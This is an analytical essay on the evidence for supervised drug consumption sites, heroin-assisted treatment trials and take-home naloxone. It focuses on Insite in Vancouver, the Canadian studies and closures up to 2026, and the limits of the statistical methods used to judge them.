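More than 8,000 people had injected at the site, most of them only a few times. The regulars, 18% of clients, made 86% of the visits. Insite was running close to capacity but accounted for less than 5% of the neighbourhood's injections, so the committee thought a large direct effect on the neighbourhood was unlikely.

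Staff had treated 336 overdoses, none of them fatal. The committee dates these overdoses "since 2006" in its summary, but between March 2004 and April 2005 in its evidence tables. According to a mathematical model, the site saved about one life a year. That estimate is far lower than the number of overdoses because most overdoses are not fatal, even without a nurse present. At Insite, only 28 of the 336 led to a hospital visit.

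The committee found that police data from 2000 to 2006 showed no increase in violent, property or drug crime after the site opened, either around it or in the wider neighbourhood. The committee gave little weight to the drug crime figures, which depend heavily on how hard the police look for such crime. It also found no evidence that the site increased drug use or relapse, though nobody had surveyed drug use among schoolchildren or the general public since the site opened.

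The committee was more doubtful about the site's effect on HIV. Modellers had estimated that the site spent between $52,000 and $155,000 for each infection it prevented. With a budget of $3 million a year, that would mean it prevented between 19 and 58 infections a year. The estimates depended on how often people in the neighbourhood shared needles, but there was little local data on this, and the modellers' assumptions did not convince the committee.

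A control group would have helped with several of these questions. Clients reported sharing needles less as they used the site more, but most of their injections still took place elsewhere, where nobody could verify what they reported. The committee wanted more objective measurements and a comparison group before concluding with confidence that the site changed behaviour elsewhere. It wanted large, long-term studies that matched clients with non-clients of similar health and drug use to learn whether clients' overdose death rates fell. It also wanted to compare Insite with other ways of getting people into treatment. Use of detoxification services had risen by 30% after the opening, but outreach workers might have achieved as much for less money.

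Such comparisons could have distinguished the site's effects from those of a citywide change in drugs or policing, but not from those of unrecorded differences between clients and non-clients.

### Overdose deaths within 500 metres

Three years later, Marshall, Milloy and colleagues (2011) published a larger study of deaths, *Reduction in overdose mortality*. They used coroners' records to locate all 290 accidental overdose deaths from illicit drugs in Vancouver between 2001 and 2005, and compared the area within 500 metres of Insite, where over 70% of its frequent users lived, with the rest of the city. The rates below are per 100,000 person-years, where a person-year is one resident living there for one year.

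| | Within 500 metres | Rest of the city |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before opening | 56 in 22,066 person-years | 113 in 1,479,792 person-years |
| Deaths after opening | 33 in 19,991 person-years | 88 in 1,271,246 person-years |
| Death rate before | 253.8 | 7.6 |
| Death rate after | 165.1 | 6.9 |
| Absolute fall | 88.7 | 0.7 |
| Percentage fall | 35.0% | 9.3% |

This is a difference-in-differences comparison, and there are two ways to calculate it. Subtracting one absolute fall from the other gives

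88.7 − 0.7 = 88.0 fewer deaths per 100,000 person-years.

Alternatively, the death rate near the site fell to 0.650 of its earlier level, while the rate elsewhere fell to 0.907 of its earlier level. Dividing one by the other gives

0.650 / 0.907 = 0.72,

or 28% fewer deaths than if the area had followed the city's percentage trend.

The choice matters because the death rate near Insite started out 33 times as high as elsewhere. If the site had done nothing and weaker heroin had cut everyone's risk by 10%, deaths would have fallen by about 25 per 100,000 near the site and by less than 1 per 100,000 elsewhere. Subtraction would then wrongly suggest that Insite had prevented almost 25 deaths per 100,000, while the ratio would correctly show no effect.

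The ratio therefore seems the better measure here, but the result is much less certain on that scale. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.43 to 1.20, so the data are compatible with anything from a 57% reduction in deaths to a 20% increase. Marshall and colleagues tested the absolute difference instead and found it just statistically significant (*p* = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). A reduction is still more likely than an increase, but the evidence for it is weaker than the comparison of 35% with 9% suggests.

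Marshall and colleagues also found that the fall in deaths shrank with distance from the site and was negligible beyond a kilometre. This resembles a dose-response gradient, but an equal percentage fall across the city would have produced a similar pattern, because they measured the fall in absolute terms and deaths were already concentrated around the site.

Having only one site also makes it hard to separate Insite's effect from that of anything else that changed in those few blocks after September 2003, and more precise death counts would not help. The researchers checked for several such changes. Enrolment in methadone treatment followed the same trend among clients living near the site and those farther away, and a separate cohort in the neighbourhood was injecting heroin and cocaine about as often in 2005 as in 2001. But the number of residents near the site had grown by 14%, and if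 the newcomers did not use drugs, they would have lowered the death rate without anyone's risk changing. With the population held at its 2001 level, the fall in the death rate near the site was 30% and no longer statistically significant.

The size of the estimated effect is also hard to reconcile with the committee's figures. If about 50 people a year died of overdoses in the neighbourhood and Insite hosted 5% of the injections, preventing every death among those injections would save two or three people a year. The death rates imply that it saved six to eight, depending on the scale. Insite may have drawn the most dangerous injections, since its frequent visitors were more likely to be homeless, and what clients learned there may have made their injections elsewhere safer. Chance or another local change could also account for part of the gap.

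An outside event can easily spoil a study of one site, as had already happened in Sydney. The city's supervised injecting centre opened in 2001 as an 18-month trial, also with a formal evaluation. Staff treated 409 overdoses in 56,861 visits, about five times Vancouver's rate, and nobody died. The evaluators estimated that the centre prevented at least four deaths a year, according to the summary in Health Canada's 2008 report, but they found no evidence that it changed the number of deaths in the area. Australia's heroin supply had shrunk sharply just before the centre opened, and overdoses had fallen across the state, so there was little chance of isolating the centre's effect. Researchers evaluating Melbourne's site still rely on cohorts and linked health records, as described in the protocol for the *Supervised Injecting Room Cohort Study (SIRX)*.

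### The minister and the Supreme Court

The Vancouver death study came too late for the minister's decision. Coroners can take years to complete their investigations, and the researchers did not have all the files until 2009. In May 2008, two months after his experts reported, Clement had told a parliamentary committee that the scientific evidence was mixed but that the "public policy is clear", and had described the site as "a failure of public policy".

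The Portland Hotel Society, two of Insite's clients and a local organisation of drug users had gone to court to keep it open. A trial judge ruled in Insite's favour in 2008 and let it continue operating while the government appealed. On 30 September 2011 all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada ordered the minister to grant a new exemption at once.

The judges upheld the drug law's ban on possession because the minister could make exceptions. But he had to use that power in accordance with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which protects life, liberty and security of the person. They held that his refusal to exempt the site violated the Charter. It was arbitrary because closing the site would undermine the law's own aims of protecting health and public safety. It was also grossly disproportionate because the danger to clients far outweighed any benefit of applying the law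 uniformly.

The court relied on the trial judge's findings, which drew on the expert committee's report. It noted that crime had not increased and that none of the 336 overdoses had been fatal, repeating the mistaken date for the overdoses. It did not cite the study by Marshall and colleagues, which had appeared five months earlier.

The court wrote, "Insite saves lives. Its benefits have been proven." The committee had been much more careful, saying there was no direct evidence that such sites affect overdose death rates. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the committee was asking whether fewer people died overall, which requires a comparison group, and the court was asking whether closing the site would endanger its clients. Nobody needs a trial to establish that a person who stops breathing is safer beside a nurse with oxygen than alone in an alley. Still, "proven" was too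 strong for the site's wider benefits, particularly its effect on HIV.

The court also set a standard for future decisions. Where the evidence indicates that a site will reduce death and disease, and there is "little or no evidence" that it will harm public safety, the minister should generally grant an exemption. The minister must consider:

- any evidence about the site's effect on crime;
- local conditions that show a need for it;
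- the rules under which it will operate;
- the resources available to maintain it;
- support or opposition in the community.

A minister could no longer refuse on policy grounds alone when people's lives and health were at stake. Applicants still had to show a likely benefit but did not need a randomized trial. A minister who wanted to refuse would usually need evidence of harm.

After the ruling, the minister could still withdraw Insite's exemption if circumstances at the site changed, but a new government could not end the exemption simply because it disliked the idea. This protected a service that appeared to be working. It also made approving a pilot a bigger commitment, which weakened the case for trying uncertain measures, since that case is strongest when the government can easily stop them.

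Parliament later added conditions for exemptions that made approval of a new site "near impossible", according to Vancouver Coastal Health's *Insite receives annual Health Canada exemption*. By then Insite's nurses had supervised more than 1.8 million injections and staff had intervened in over 1,500 overdoses, still without a death. In March 2016, after the Conservatives had lost power, Health Canada gave Insite a four-year exemption, and the health authority announced plans for more sites, as The Georgia Straight reported in *VCH uses news of extended Insite exemption*. Researchers would eventually have more than one Canadian site to study.

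## Closing supervised consumption sites: mixed evidence and contested studies

Canada opened many more supervised consumption sites after overdose deaths surged in 2016. Staff at the federally exempted sites responded to more than 60,000 overdoses between 2017 and 2024 and reported no deaths on the premises. As with Insite, these figures do not show how many of the people who overdosed would have died elsewhere, or whether fewer people died in the surrounding cities.

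Caulkins, Pardo and Kilmer (2019), in *Supervised consumption sites*, reviewed the better studies with this gap in mind. They called the causal evidence of benefit "minimal", but saw "little basis for concern about adverse effects". The published research was almost unanimous in favour of the sites, and they thought it often overlooked four distinctions:

- *Inside and outside.* Staff can treat an overdose in front of them, but clients take most of their drugs elsewhere, and a site may or may not change what they do there.
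- *Supervision and other services.* Sites also hand out syringes and naloxone, which a city could distribute without providing booths.
- *Association and causation.* Deaths may fall after a site opens because the drug supply has changed.
- *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness.* A site may save lives and still save fewer than the same money would save if a government spent it on treatment.

Caulkins and colleagues noted that people require different amounts of evidence depending on context and prior beliefs, and did not conclude that governments should reject the sites. Someone who expects little harm requires less evidence and can support a site while agreeing that the causal evidence is limited.

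### The call for randomized trials

May, Holloway and Bennett (2019) asked for more rigorous evaluations, including randomized trials, in their reply, *The need to broaden and strengthen the evidence base*. Their 2018 meta-analysis had found little benefit from the sites, but the journal had retracted it because of flaws in its methods. The retraction removed one piece of evidence against the sites but did not show that they work.

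A trial that turned clients away at random would raise the same ethical objection as at Insite. Researchers could randomize neighbourhoods instead, but the trial would have to be very large. If a site supervises 5% of local injections, as Insite did, preventing every death from those injections lowers the neighbourhood's total by about 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small, a trial would need to record about 12,000 deaths, roughly two years of opioid deaths in Canada. A trial could more easily measure common outcomes, such as how many clients start treatment.

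### Six Canadian studies

In *Supervised consumption sites and population-level overdose mortality* (2025), Gariépy, Prowse and colleagues at Canada's public health agency looked for studies of deaths in the wider population and found six, all Canadian and published between 2016 and 2024.

| Place and period | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2015–2017 | Matched areas without a site | No significant difference in the trend in deaths |
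| Ontario, 2014–2021 | Synthetic controls | No significant effect overall; fewer deaths in London and Thunder Bay |
| Ontario, 2014–2021 | No formal control | Death rate stable in health units with sites, rising in those without |
| Four Alberta cities, 2013–2019 | None | 5.9 fewer deaths a month in Edmonton; no significant change in Calgary, Lethbridge or Red Deer |
| Alberta, 2017–2020 | None | More visits went with fewer fentanyl deaths |
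| Toronto, 2017 and 2019 | Areas more than 500 metres from a site | 67% fewer deaths near sites, 24% fewer farther away |

Gariépy and colleagues put the most trust in the two controlled studies at the top of the table, neither of which found a significant province-wide effect. *Evaluating the population-level effects of overdose prevention sites and supervised consumption sites* (Panagiotoglou, 2022) covers 25 sites that opened in 14 of British Columbia's 89 health areas. Panagiotoglou found significant declines in reported overdoses, paramedic attendance and emergency visits, but not in deaths. She had to leave out Vancouver's Downtown Eastside, where overdose deaths were highest, because no other area was similar enough to compare it with.

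The Alberta correlation is the weakest evidence in the table. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, visits to the province's sites fell by 64% while fentanyl deaths rose by 118%, and the pandemic could have caused both. *Using health service data to understand unregulated toxic drug deaths in Alberta* reports a similar correlation for Calgary. Citywide deaths there also rose and fell with the share of drug use at the site that ended in an overdose, which suggests the strength of the drugs was driving the deaths.

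### How the size of the area changes the answer

Suppose that 30 people a year die of overdoses within 500 metres of a new site, and that the site prevents 10 of those deaths. Overdose deaths in that area fall by a third. If the surrounding health unit has 300 overdose deaths a year, preventing 10 lowers the total by about 3%, while chance alone typically moves it up or down by 17 deaths. Ontario's health units range from 630 to 266,291 square kilometres, and less than 1% of the occasions on which people risk an overdose happen at its sites. A province-wide study could therefore find no effect even if every site worked perfectly.

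Studies of small areas can also show effects that are not real. Governments tend to open sites where deaths have just peaked, and deaths usually fall after an unusually bad year even without a site. Drug users may move a few streets away, so some deaths occur there instead. Researchers who test many towns separately will find a few significant results by chance, which could explain the results for London and Thunder Bay.

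Applying the earlier Insite calculation to the Toronto study gives a ratio of 0.33 / 0.76 = 0.43, or 57% fewer deaths than if the areas near sites had followed the rest of the city. The difference is large, but the researchers compared only May to July of each year. In a correction, Gariépy and colleagues (2026) added that the Toronto team had also adjusted for neighbourhood demographics and other drug services, and still found fewer deaths closer to sites. They still judged the study to have a high risk of bias. The Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians was less careful in its March 2025 statement, *Closure of Supervised Consumption Sites in Canada*, which cited the 67% fall near sites as a demonstrated reduction and did not mention the 24% fall in the rest of the city.

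### Red Deer and Lethbridge

Closing a site also creates a natural experiment. On 24 September 2024 the government of Alberta announced that it would close Red Deer's overdose prevention site, a smaller kind of supervised consumption site, and it closed the site on 31 March 2025. Alberta requires sites to collect clients' health-care numbers, so researchers could follow clients through medical records after they stopped coming. Earlier studies had mostly relied on volunteers or on figures for whole populations.

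Nathaniel Day and colleagues at the Canadian Centre of Recovery Excellence (CoRE), an agency created by the Alberta government, published the results in the journal *Addiction* in March 2026. They compared 381 people who had used the Red Deer site with 300 who had used a site in Lethbridge that stayed open. According to CATIE, a Canadian organisation that provides information on HIV and hepatitis C, the study covered the 13 weeks before the announcement, the 26 weeks between it and the closure, and the 26 weeks afterwards. Each week, the researchers counted how many clients received opioid agonist therapy (drugs such as methadone that reduce craving and withdrawal), visited an emergency department, were admitted to hospital, needed an ambulance for a suspected opioid overdose, or died of any cause.

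Treatment increased. Before the announcement, 9.9% of the Red Deer clients received opioid agonist therapy in a given week, against 12.0% in Lethbridge. After the closure the figures were 16.1% and 14.4%. A simple difference-in-differences calculation gives

(16.1 − 9.9) − (14.4 − 12.0) = 3.8 percentage points,

or about 14 of the 381 clients. The number in treatment had climbed before the site closed and drifted down afterwards, though it stayed above its starting level. Hospital admissions also grew significantly faster than in Lethbridge after the closure. Day and colleagues found no significant change in emergency visits, ambulance calls or deaths.

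### What the critics found

Later that month, eight researchers set out their objections in the Ontario Drug Policy Research Network's *Critical Appraisal* (2026). Their most damaging point concerns statistical power. The study could reliably detect a change in ambulance calls only if they nearly doubled (a 96% increase). The threshold was 23% for hospital admissions and 11% for emergency visits.

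The study provides almost no evidence about deaths, because only 11 people died in total during the 26 weeks before and the 26 weeks after the closure. Even if all 11 were Red Deer clients and the closure doubled their risk of dying, a simple before-and-after test would have only about an 8% chance of reaching statistical significance, because at least 10 of the 11 deaths would have to come after the closure. Any effect on deaths was also likely to be small in Red Deer. The earlier study of four Alberta cities had estimated that opening a site there prevented 0.1 deaths a month, with a margin of error from 0.5 fewer deaths to 0.3 more.

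The province also started other services in Red Deer but not in Lethbridge. A mobile addiction clinic opened in the site's parking lot in December 2024, and on 1 April 2025, the day after the closure, a team began patrolling the area around the clock to treat overdoses. The patrol could have prevented deaths and ambulance calls that the closure would otherwise have caused. The clinic probably helped more people start treatment, though it cannot explain the initial jump in late September, two months before it opened. At best, the study estimates the effect of replacing a site with these services, which is useful to a government planning the same replacement but not to one planning only a closure.

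ODPRN's researchers also doubted the comparison with Lethbridge because the two groups' hospital admissions and ambulance calls did not appear to follow parallel trends before the closure. The drug supply changed too. Carfentanil, an extremely strong opioid, was found in 4% of the people who died of drug toxicity in Red Deer in 2024 and in 36% in 2025, while in Lethbridge the share rose from 0% to 6%. The larger rise in Red Deer would tend to make the closure look more harmful than it was, whereas the patrol would make it look safer, and nobody can say which effect was larger.

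The last complaint was about disclosure. Day and his colleagues reported that CoRE received public money, but not that it answers to the minister responsible for addiction policy, who had appointed the study's first two authors. Day also did not disclose that he had been paid to testify for Ontario in a lawsuit over that province's closures. These interests do not make the numbers wrong. They do make independent checks more important, but other researchers cannot access the health records behind the study. The critics also had views on the policy, and one of them, Elaine Hyshka of the University of Alberta, was publicly opposing further closures.

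Day had answered some doubts before the critique appeared, in a local news report, rdnewsNOW's *Study* (2026). He said that an independent ethics body had approved the research, that a leading journal had reviewed it, and that carfentanil might explain the rise in emergencies in the general population. He did not address the small number of deaths.

### From "not significant" to "no increase"

The published paper said readers should treat the lack of a significant rise in deaths or ambulance calls as "inconclusive" and not "as clear evidence of safety", according to *Flawed study on Red Deer OD prevention site closure* (2026), an Edmonton Journal opinion article by Hyshka and five other Alberta researchers.

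CoRE's own press release dropped that caution. Its headline said the closure "led to no increase in overdose deaths", but the paper had counted deaths from all causes and did not report overdose deaths separately. Failing to detect an increase also does not show that there was none. The addiction minister, Rick Wilson, then declared the findings "clear" and said the closure had not led to more deaths among clients. City Journal, a magazine published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, quoted the authors' warning but still wrote that the study showed "these sites do not save lives".

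Monty Ghosh, an addiction specialist, read the study differently. He told Global News that it was well done but provided no evidence for or against supervised consumption sites.

Opponents of the closure also drew conclusions too quickly. Ambulance crews in Red Deer responded to 263 opioid emergencies in the nine months after the closure, up from 124 in the same months of 2024. The head of the local firefighters' union told the Red Deer Advocate (2026) that the closure was directly responsible. But carfentanil had arrived, and a long-established drop-in centre for drug users had lost its provincial funding and closed its main building in the same year. The closure should also increase ambulance calls even if no more people die, because some people who would have overdosed beside a nurse will overdose in the street instead.

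The measured change in deaths depends heavily on the dates chosen. Provincial counts published by rdnewsNOW show 12 deaths in the six months before the closure and 13 in the six months after. Policy Options' *Red Deer opioid deaths rose after supervised consumption site closed* (2026), published in December, puts the increase at 58.3%. The city has about two such deaths a month, so a few deaths can account for the difference.

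### The closures in Alberta and Ontario

Ten days after the study appeared, Alberta announced it would close the only sites in Calgary and Lethbridge. Wilson called the study "one more tool" for such decisions, CJME reported, and Calgary's mayor said the evidence from Red Deer gave him "cautious optimism". Both sites closed on 30 June 2026, leaving two in Edmonton and one in Grande Prairie (Patterson, 2026, *Calgary, Lethbridge supervised consumption sites close, province shifts to treatment*). In the first ten months of 2025, the Lethbridge site recorded 39,696 visits and the Calgary site 36,312 (The Tyee, 2026, *Two More Alberta Safe Consumption Sites Close*).

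Lethbridge was the comparison site in CoRE's study, so its closure limits how long the study can be extended. Researchers still have 15 months in which one site was closed and the other open, more than twice the period that Day and colleagues analysed, but they need a different comparison after June 2026.

Ontario had earlier banned sites near schools and child-care centres, and a Postmedia column noted that four in Toronto closed on the same day as Red Deer's. In 2026 the province cut funding for others, and the site in St. Catharines closed in June. The Pointer's *The closure of Niagara’s safe consumption and treatment site causes immediate impacts* (2026) reported more overdoses and ambulance calls within weeks, but that is too short a period to separate the effect of the closure from that of a bad batch of drugs.

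City Journal pointed out that fatal overdoses in Ontario had not risen after the 2025 closures. That counts against predictions of an immediate wave of deaths, but deaths were falling across the country. *Federal officials cite decline in opioid-related deaths but warn progress is fragile* (Bronskill and Ritchie, 2026) reports that the national death rate from drug toxicity dropped by 23% in 2025, and that federal officials credited naloxone and changes in the drug supply, among other things. If a city's deaths would have fallen by 23% with its site open but fell by only 10% after it closed, the city had 17% more deaths than it would have had, even though its count went down. The same problem made effective sites look ineffective when deaths were rising.

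The courts have so far given the sites less protection than Insite received in a 2011 ruling. That ruling limited a federal minister's power to refuse an exemption from drug law, but the provinces can close a site by withdrawing its funding. A Red Deer resident argued that the closure there violated his Charter rights. A judge dismissed the case, and the resident appealed.

### The case for closing

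Alberta's ministers argue that the sites were a temporary response to an emergency and that the province should now help people stop using drugs. "People need more than survival. They need hope," Wilson said. They promised to spend the money on 30 to 40 new withdrawal beds in Calgary, and on 10 beds and an addiction clinic in Lethbridge. Caulkins and colleagues raised this question of cost-effectiveness, and supporters of the sites cannot answer it by pointing to overdoses that staff reversed. The Red Deer study's results don't settle it either, because the study did not compare the cost of the services.

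The governments also have a fair complaint about data. City Journal notes that no province other than Alberta makes sites collect the identifiers needed to follow clients over time, and that results can look too favourable if researchers lose track of people who become very ill or die. Alberta did collect the identifiers, and could strengthen its case by letting outside researchers repeat the analysis.

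Disorder around a site, such as needles left on doorsteps, harms residents even if the site saves lives. In Lethbridge, the city council asked the province to close the site and spend the money on other services. Hyshka predicts that closures will make disorder worse by moving drug use from private booths into parkades, washrooms and streets.

Some evidence on how sites affect a neighbourhood comes from New York, where two have operated since 2021, in East Harlem and Washington Heights. The city approved them, although federal law prohibits running premises for illegal drug use. Allen, Basaraba and colleagues (2026), in *Overdose prevention centers*, found no significant change in consumer spending or foot traffic around either site, but their estimates were imprecise. In East Harlem the estimated effect on spending was a fall of $21.96, with a standard error of $40.53, so the study is better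 evidence against a collapse in local trade than against a modest loss. Spending is also a poor proxy for what many residents object to. CBS News' *These NYC centers allow heroin and crack use in-house* describes continuing opposition from some neighbours after nearly five years.

Such opposition can stop a site before there is anything to evaluate. In 2026 British Columbia's government cancelled a planned site in Vancouver three months after announcing it, following complaints from residents, businesses and the city (Global News, *B.C. government cancels Vancouver overdose prevention site*). Objections to the original location also delayed Manitoba's first site, but it was due to open fully in Winnipeg on 11 August 2026 (The Canadian Press, *Manitoba’s first supervised consumption site set to fully open*, 2026). An Indigenous health organisation runs it from Tuesday to Saturday, late morning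 to early evening, so drug use at night or on a Monday will still happen elsewhere.

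## Heroin prescription and take-home naloxone: when trials were attempted

People who call for randomized trials of supervised consumption sites assume that such trials are possible in drug policy. Researchers have tested this assumption with prescribed heroin and with take-home naloxone, a supply of the overdose antidote that drug users keep at hand. They answered most of their questions in the heroin trials but had difficulty with the naloxone research, mostly for practical reasons.

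### Switzerland's programme without a control group

The standard treatment for heroin addiction is methadone, a long-acting opioid that patients usually swallow once a day. In the early 1990s Switzerland had plenty of methadone places, but some people kept injecting street heroin. From 1994 the government let clinics offer these people pharmaceutical heroin, which they injected on the premises while staff watched. Ambros Uchtenhagen, one of the investigators, writes in *Heroin Assisted Treatment for Opiate Addicts* that patients had to have been dependent for at least two years and to have failed at least two earlier treatments. Over 1,000 people had joined by the end of 1996.

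The researchers followed these patients and compared their outcomes with their condition on arrival. Among those who stayed for 18 months, the share using street heroin daily fell from 81% to 6%, and homelessness fell from 12% to 1%. The share with a job rose from 14% to 32%.

The World Health Organization convened a panel to review the results after the UN's narcotics control board expressed concern about the programme. Ali, Auriacombe and colleagues (1999), in *Report of the External Panel*, accepted that clinics could prescribe injectable heroin safely under close control, but not that heroin had caused the patients' improvements. The patients had also received frequent contact with staff, medical care and help with their social problems, any of which could have caused the improvements. Without a control group, nobody could tell how many patients would have improved with no treatment at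 all.

The Swiss planned randomized comparisons of injectable heroin with injectable morphine and injectable methadone, but many people assigned to morphine or methadone left before their first dose. The investigators cut those studies to six weeks and used them mainly to record side effects. One small trial in Geneva ran for six months, with 51 people who received either heroin or a place on a waiting list and another treatment, usually methadone. The heroin group did better, but it also got more care, so the panel's objection still applied. When the wait ended, only nine people in the control group (38%) took up heroin treatment, according to *Randomised trial of heroin maintenance programme for addicts*. Many of the others were by then doing well on methadone.

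Swiss voters decided without waiting for better evidence. In 1997, 71% rejected an initiative that would have ended heroin prescription. In June 1999, the year of the panel's report, 54% upheld a federal decree that allowed it to continue, and in 2008, 68% approved a law that made it permanent. The panel's objection mattered less to voters, who were judging heroin and care together, than to scientists or to any government deciding whether to pay for heroin or for better-staffed methadone clinics.

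### Trials against methadone

Other countries took up that question. *Medical prescription of heroin to treatment resistant heroin addicts* (2003) reports two Dutch trials, one of inhaled heroin and one of injected heroin. In *Heroin-assisted treatment for opioid dependence*, Haasen, Verthein and colleagues (2007) reported the largest trial, which ran in seven German cities. In *NAOMI*, Gartry, Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues (2009) describe how they set up the Canadian trial of that name in Vancouver and Montreal. Lintzeris, Strang and colleagues (2006) set out the British design in *Methodology for the Randomised Injecting Opioid Treatment Trial (RIOTT)*. Each trial lasted a year except the British one, which lasted six months.

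| Trial | People | Comparison treatment | Main result, heroin against comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, inhaled heroin | 375 | Methadone alone | Improved in health or social functioning: 49.7% against 26.9% |
| Netherlands, injected heroin | 174 | Methadone alone | Same measure: 55.5% against 31.2% |
| Germany | 1,015 | Methadone, with the same kinds of counselling | Health improved: 80.0% against 74.0%. Illicit drug use fell: 69.1% against 55.2% |
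| Canada | 226, plus 25 given hydromorphone | Methadone | Still in treatment: 87.8% against 54.1%. Less illicit drug use or other illegal activity: 67.0% against 47.7% |
| Britain | 127 in three groups | Oral methadone at carefully adjusted doses | At least half of urine tests free of street heroin: 72% against 27% |

In the German trial, 80% of heroin patients got healthier, but so did 74% of methadone patients, so heroin added only six percentage points. A study without a control group, like the Swiss one, would have found only the 80% figure, and many readers would have credited the heroin. Physical health had started improving in the month before anyone received either drug. Haasen and colleagues attributed this partly to doctors treating urgent problems and partly to regression to the mean, the tendency of people who enter a study at their worst to be better when next measured.

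The German researchers also addressed the panel's objection by randomizing every participant twice, once to heroin or methadone and once to one of two standard packages of counselling. Heroin did better than methadone when they adjusted for the type of counselling, which itself made no significant difference.

Heroin patients still saw staff up to three times a day, far more often than methadone patients did. The British trial helps here because a third group injected methadone under the same supervision. Only 39% of them reached the target for street heroin, against 72% on heroin, so supervised injecting cannot explain most of the benefit. But in a later Canadian trial with 202 participants, injected hydromorphone, a legal painkiller, worked about as well as injected heroin. Kilmer, Taylor and colleagues (2018), in *Considering Heroin-Assisted Treatment and Supervised Drug Consumption Sites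 in the United States*, suggest that the advantage may come from injecting and not from heroin itself, but the British result makes that unlikely to be the whole explanation. Perhaps patients need an injected drug that acts quickly and gives an effect they want, though with about 40 people in each British group, the evidence for this is weak.

Patients could not be blinded to which drug they received, and some were disappointed. In Germany, 28.8% of the people assigned to methadone never started it, compared with 2.3% of those assigned to heroin. This difference exaggerates heroin's advantage in keeping patients in treatment. Among everyone randomized, 67.2% of the heroin group and 40.0% of the methadone group stayed in treatment for the year. Among those who started, the gap was much smaller, at 68.3% and 56.3%. Kilmer and colleagues add that heroin patients could switch to methadone and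 still count as retained, while methadone patients could not switch to heroin.

### Why an ethics committee could approve them

A trial that randomly denied people clean needles would leave some of them using dirty ones. The heroin trials, by contrast, gave the control group methadone, the best-proven treatment available, often with closer attention than at an ordinary clinic. Almost none of these participants could have got heroin legally outside the trials, so being assigned to methadone did not deprive them of a treatment they would otherwise have had.

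It was also uncertain which group would be better off, because heroin carries risks even in a clinic. In Germany, serious medical events possibly caused by the treatment drug happened once in every 2,572 days of heroin treatment and once in every 6,501 days of methadone treatment. Most of the events in the heroin group came within minutes of an injection, usually because the patient's breathing slowed. Staff were there to treat these patients, and nobody died from the prescribed drugs.

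The doubt that justified randomizing was real, although a critic could object that methadone is a poor offer to someone it has already failed. *Differential long-term outcomes for voluntary and involuntary transition* shows that the Canadians applied this entry rule strictly, requiring participants to have tried methadone at a reasonable dose for at least 30 days. But past failure turned out to be a weak guide to what would happen next. The German control group improved a great deal, and so did many people on the Geneva waiting list.

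Stopping treatment was harder to justify. When the Dutch researchers withdrew heroin at the end of the trial, 94 of the 115 patients who had responded to it (82%) deteriorated rapidly. The trial allowed such patients to be readmitted, and most of them went back on heroin. The Canadian protocol gave patients three months to move to other treatments, most likely methadone, which had already proved ineffective for them.

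The trials left open the large question of whether heroin treatment saves lives. Twelve people died in the German trial, five in the heroin group and seven in the methadone group, which is far too few to answer it. Researchers could run these trials because street heroin use and poor health are common enough in this population for a trial of a few hundred people to detect a difference.

In the Dutch figures that Kilmer and colleagues reproduce, the heroin programme cost €17,634 per patient per year and the methadone programme €1,412. When policing, health care and damage from crime were included, each heroin patient cost society about €12,800 a year less than a methadone patient. Nearly all of that saving comes from estimates of crime, the least certain part of such calculations, and it does not go to the clinic's funder. The British trial clinics closed when their government funding ended,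 although *'This is hardcore'* notes that injectable treatment became a recognised second-line option there in 2012.

### Canada asks for Canadian evidence

The Portland Hotel Society, which later helped to run Insite, applied in January 2001 for permission to prescribe heroin in Vancouver. Federal officials replied that a Canadian study would have to come first. The first patients did not enter the NAOMI trial until March 2005. Gartry and colleagues blame the delay partly on a shortage of research money, trouble finding a building in Vancouver, and Health Canada's insistence on freeze-dried heroin, which cost about eight times what they had planned for.

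In January 2006 the society asked again, this time citing the European results. Health Canada answered on 14 February that "sound evidence is needed to demonstrate its effectiveness in the Canadian context". Small and Drucker (2006), in *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy*, called this unethical. They asked whether a breast cancer drug that worked in Switzerland and Britain would need a new trial in Canada, and then another in each province. Dan Small was affiliated with the society whose application had been refused.

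There was a reasonable case for caution. The Dutch trials were the only large ones published in full, and the bigger of them used inhaled heroin, while Canada planned to supply it for injection. A 2005 Cochrane systematic review had concluded that the Swiss and Dutch studies differed too much to settle whether heroin prescription worked. Many of Vancouver's injectors used cocaine, which heroin does not replace. A trial was also already running, and few people would have agreed to be randomly assigned to a treatment that might be methadone if a nearby clinic had started offering heroin to everyone who qualified.

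These arguments support finishing the trial, but not everything the government did. Officials did not name a difference between Canada and Europe that was likely to reverse the European result. Cocaine use was the best candidate, but the German participants, whose full results came out a year later, had used cocaine on about half the days in the month before they joined. The government could also have let NAOMI patients return to heroin treatment if they deteriorated after their year of treatment ended, as the Dutch did, while keeping the random assignment intact. If the Dutch results for injected heroin applied in Canada, each year without the treatment meant about 24 fewer people improving for every 100 who could have had it.

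The government's response to the trial results is the best test of whether officials wanted evidence or time. NAOMI's main findings, published in 2009, agreed with the European ones, but the government still did not make heroin a regular treatment. When the hydromorphone trial ended, the government tried to stop doctors from continuing to give heroin to former participants, and the Supreme Court of British Columbia blocked it with an injunction. The Vancouver clinic did not open heroin treatment to suitable patients who had not been in a trial until 2017. The demand for local evidence was defensible when officials first made it in 2001 and harder to defend in 2006. NAOMI's findings met that demand in 2009, so refusing the treatment after that was a policy choice.

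### Naloxone for people leaving prison

Naloxone blocks the effect of opioids and restarts breathing within minutes. Hospitals have used it for over 50 years, and projects began giving it to drug users and their families in the 1990s (Moustaqim-Barrette, Dhillon and colleagues, 2021, *Take-home naloxone programs for suspected opioid overdose in community settings*). Naloxone clearly reverses overdoses, but this doesn't establish that handing out kits reduces deaths, because someone with a kit has to be present and use it in time.

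In *Impact of harm minimization interventions on reducing blood-borne infection transmission*, an overview of earlier reviews, Tonin, Alves da Costa and Fernandez-Llimos (2024) classed the evidence on take-home naloxone programmes as inconclusive. In one review they cite, 2,249 of 2,336 kit uses successfully reversed an overdose. Like the overdose counts from supervised consumption sites, this figure doesn't show how many deaths were prevented, because most people who overdose would have survived anyway.

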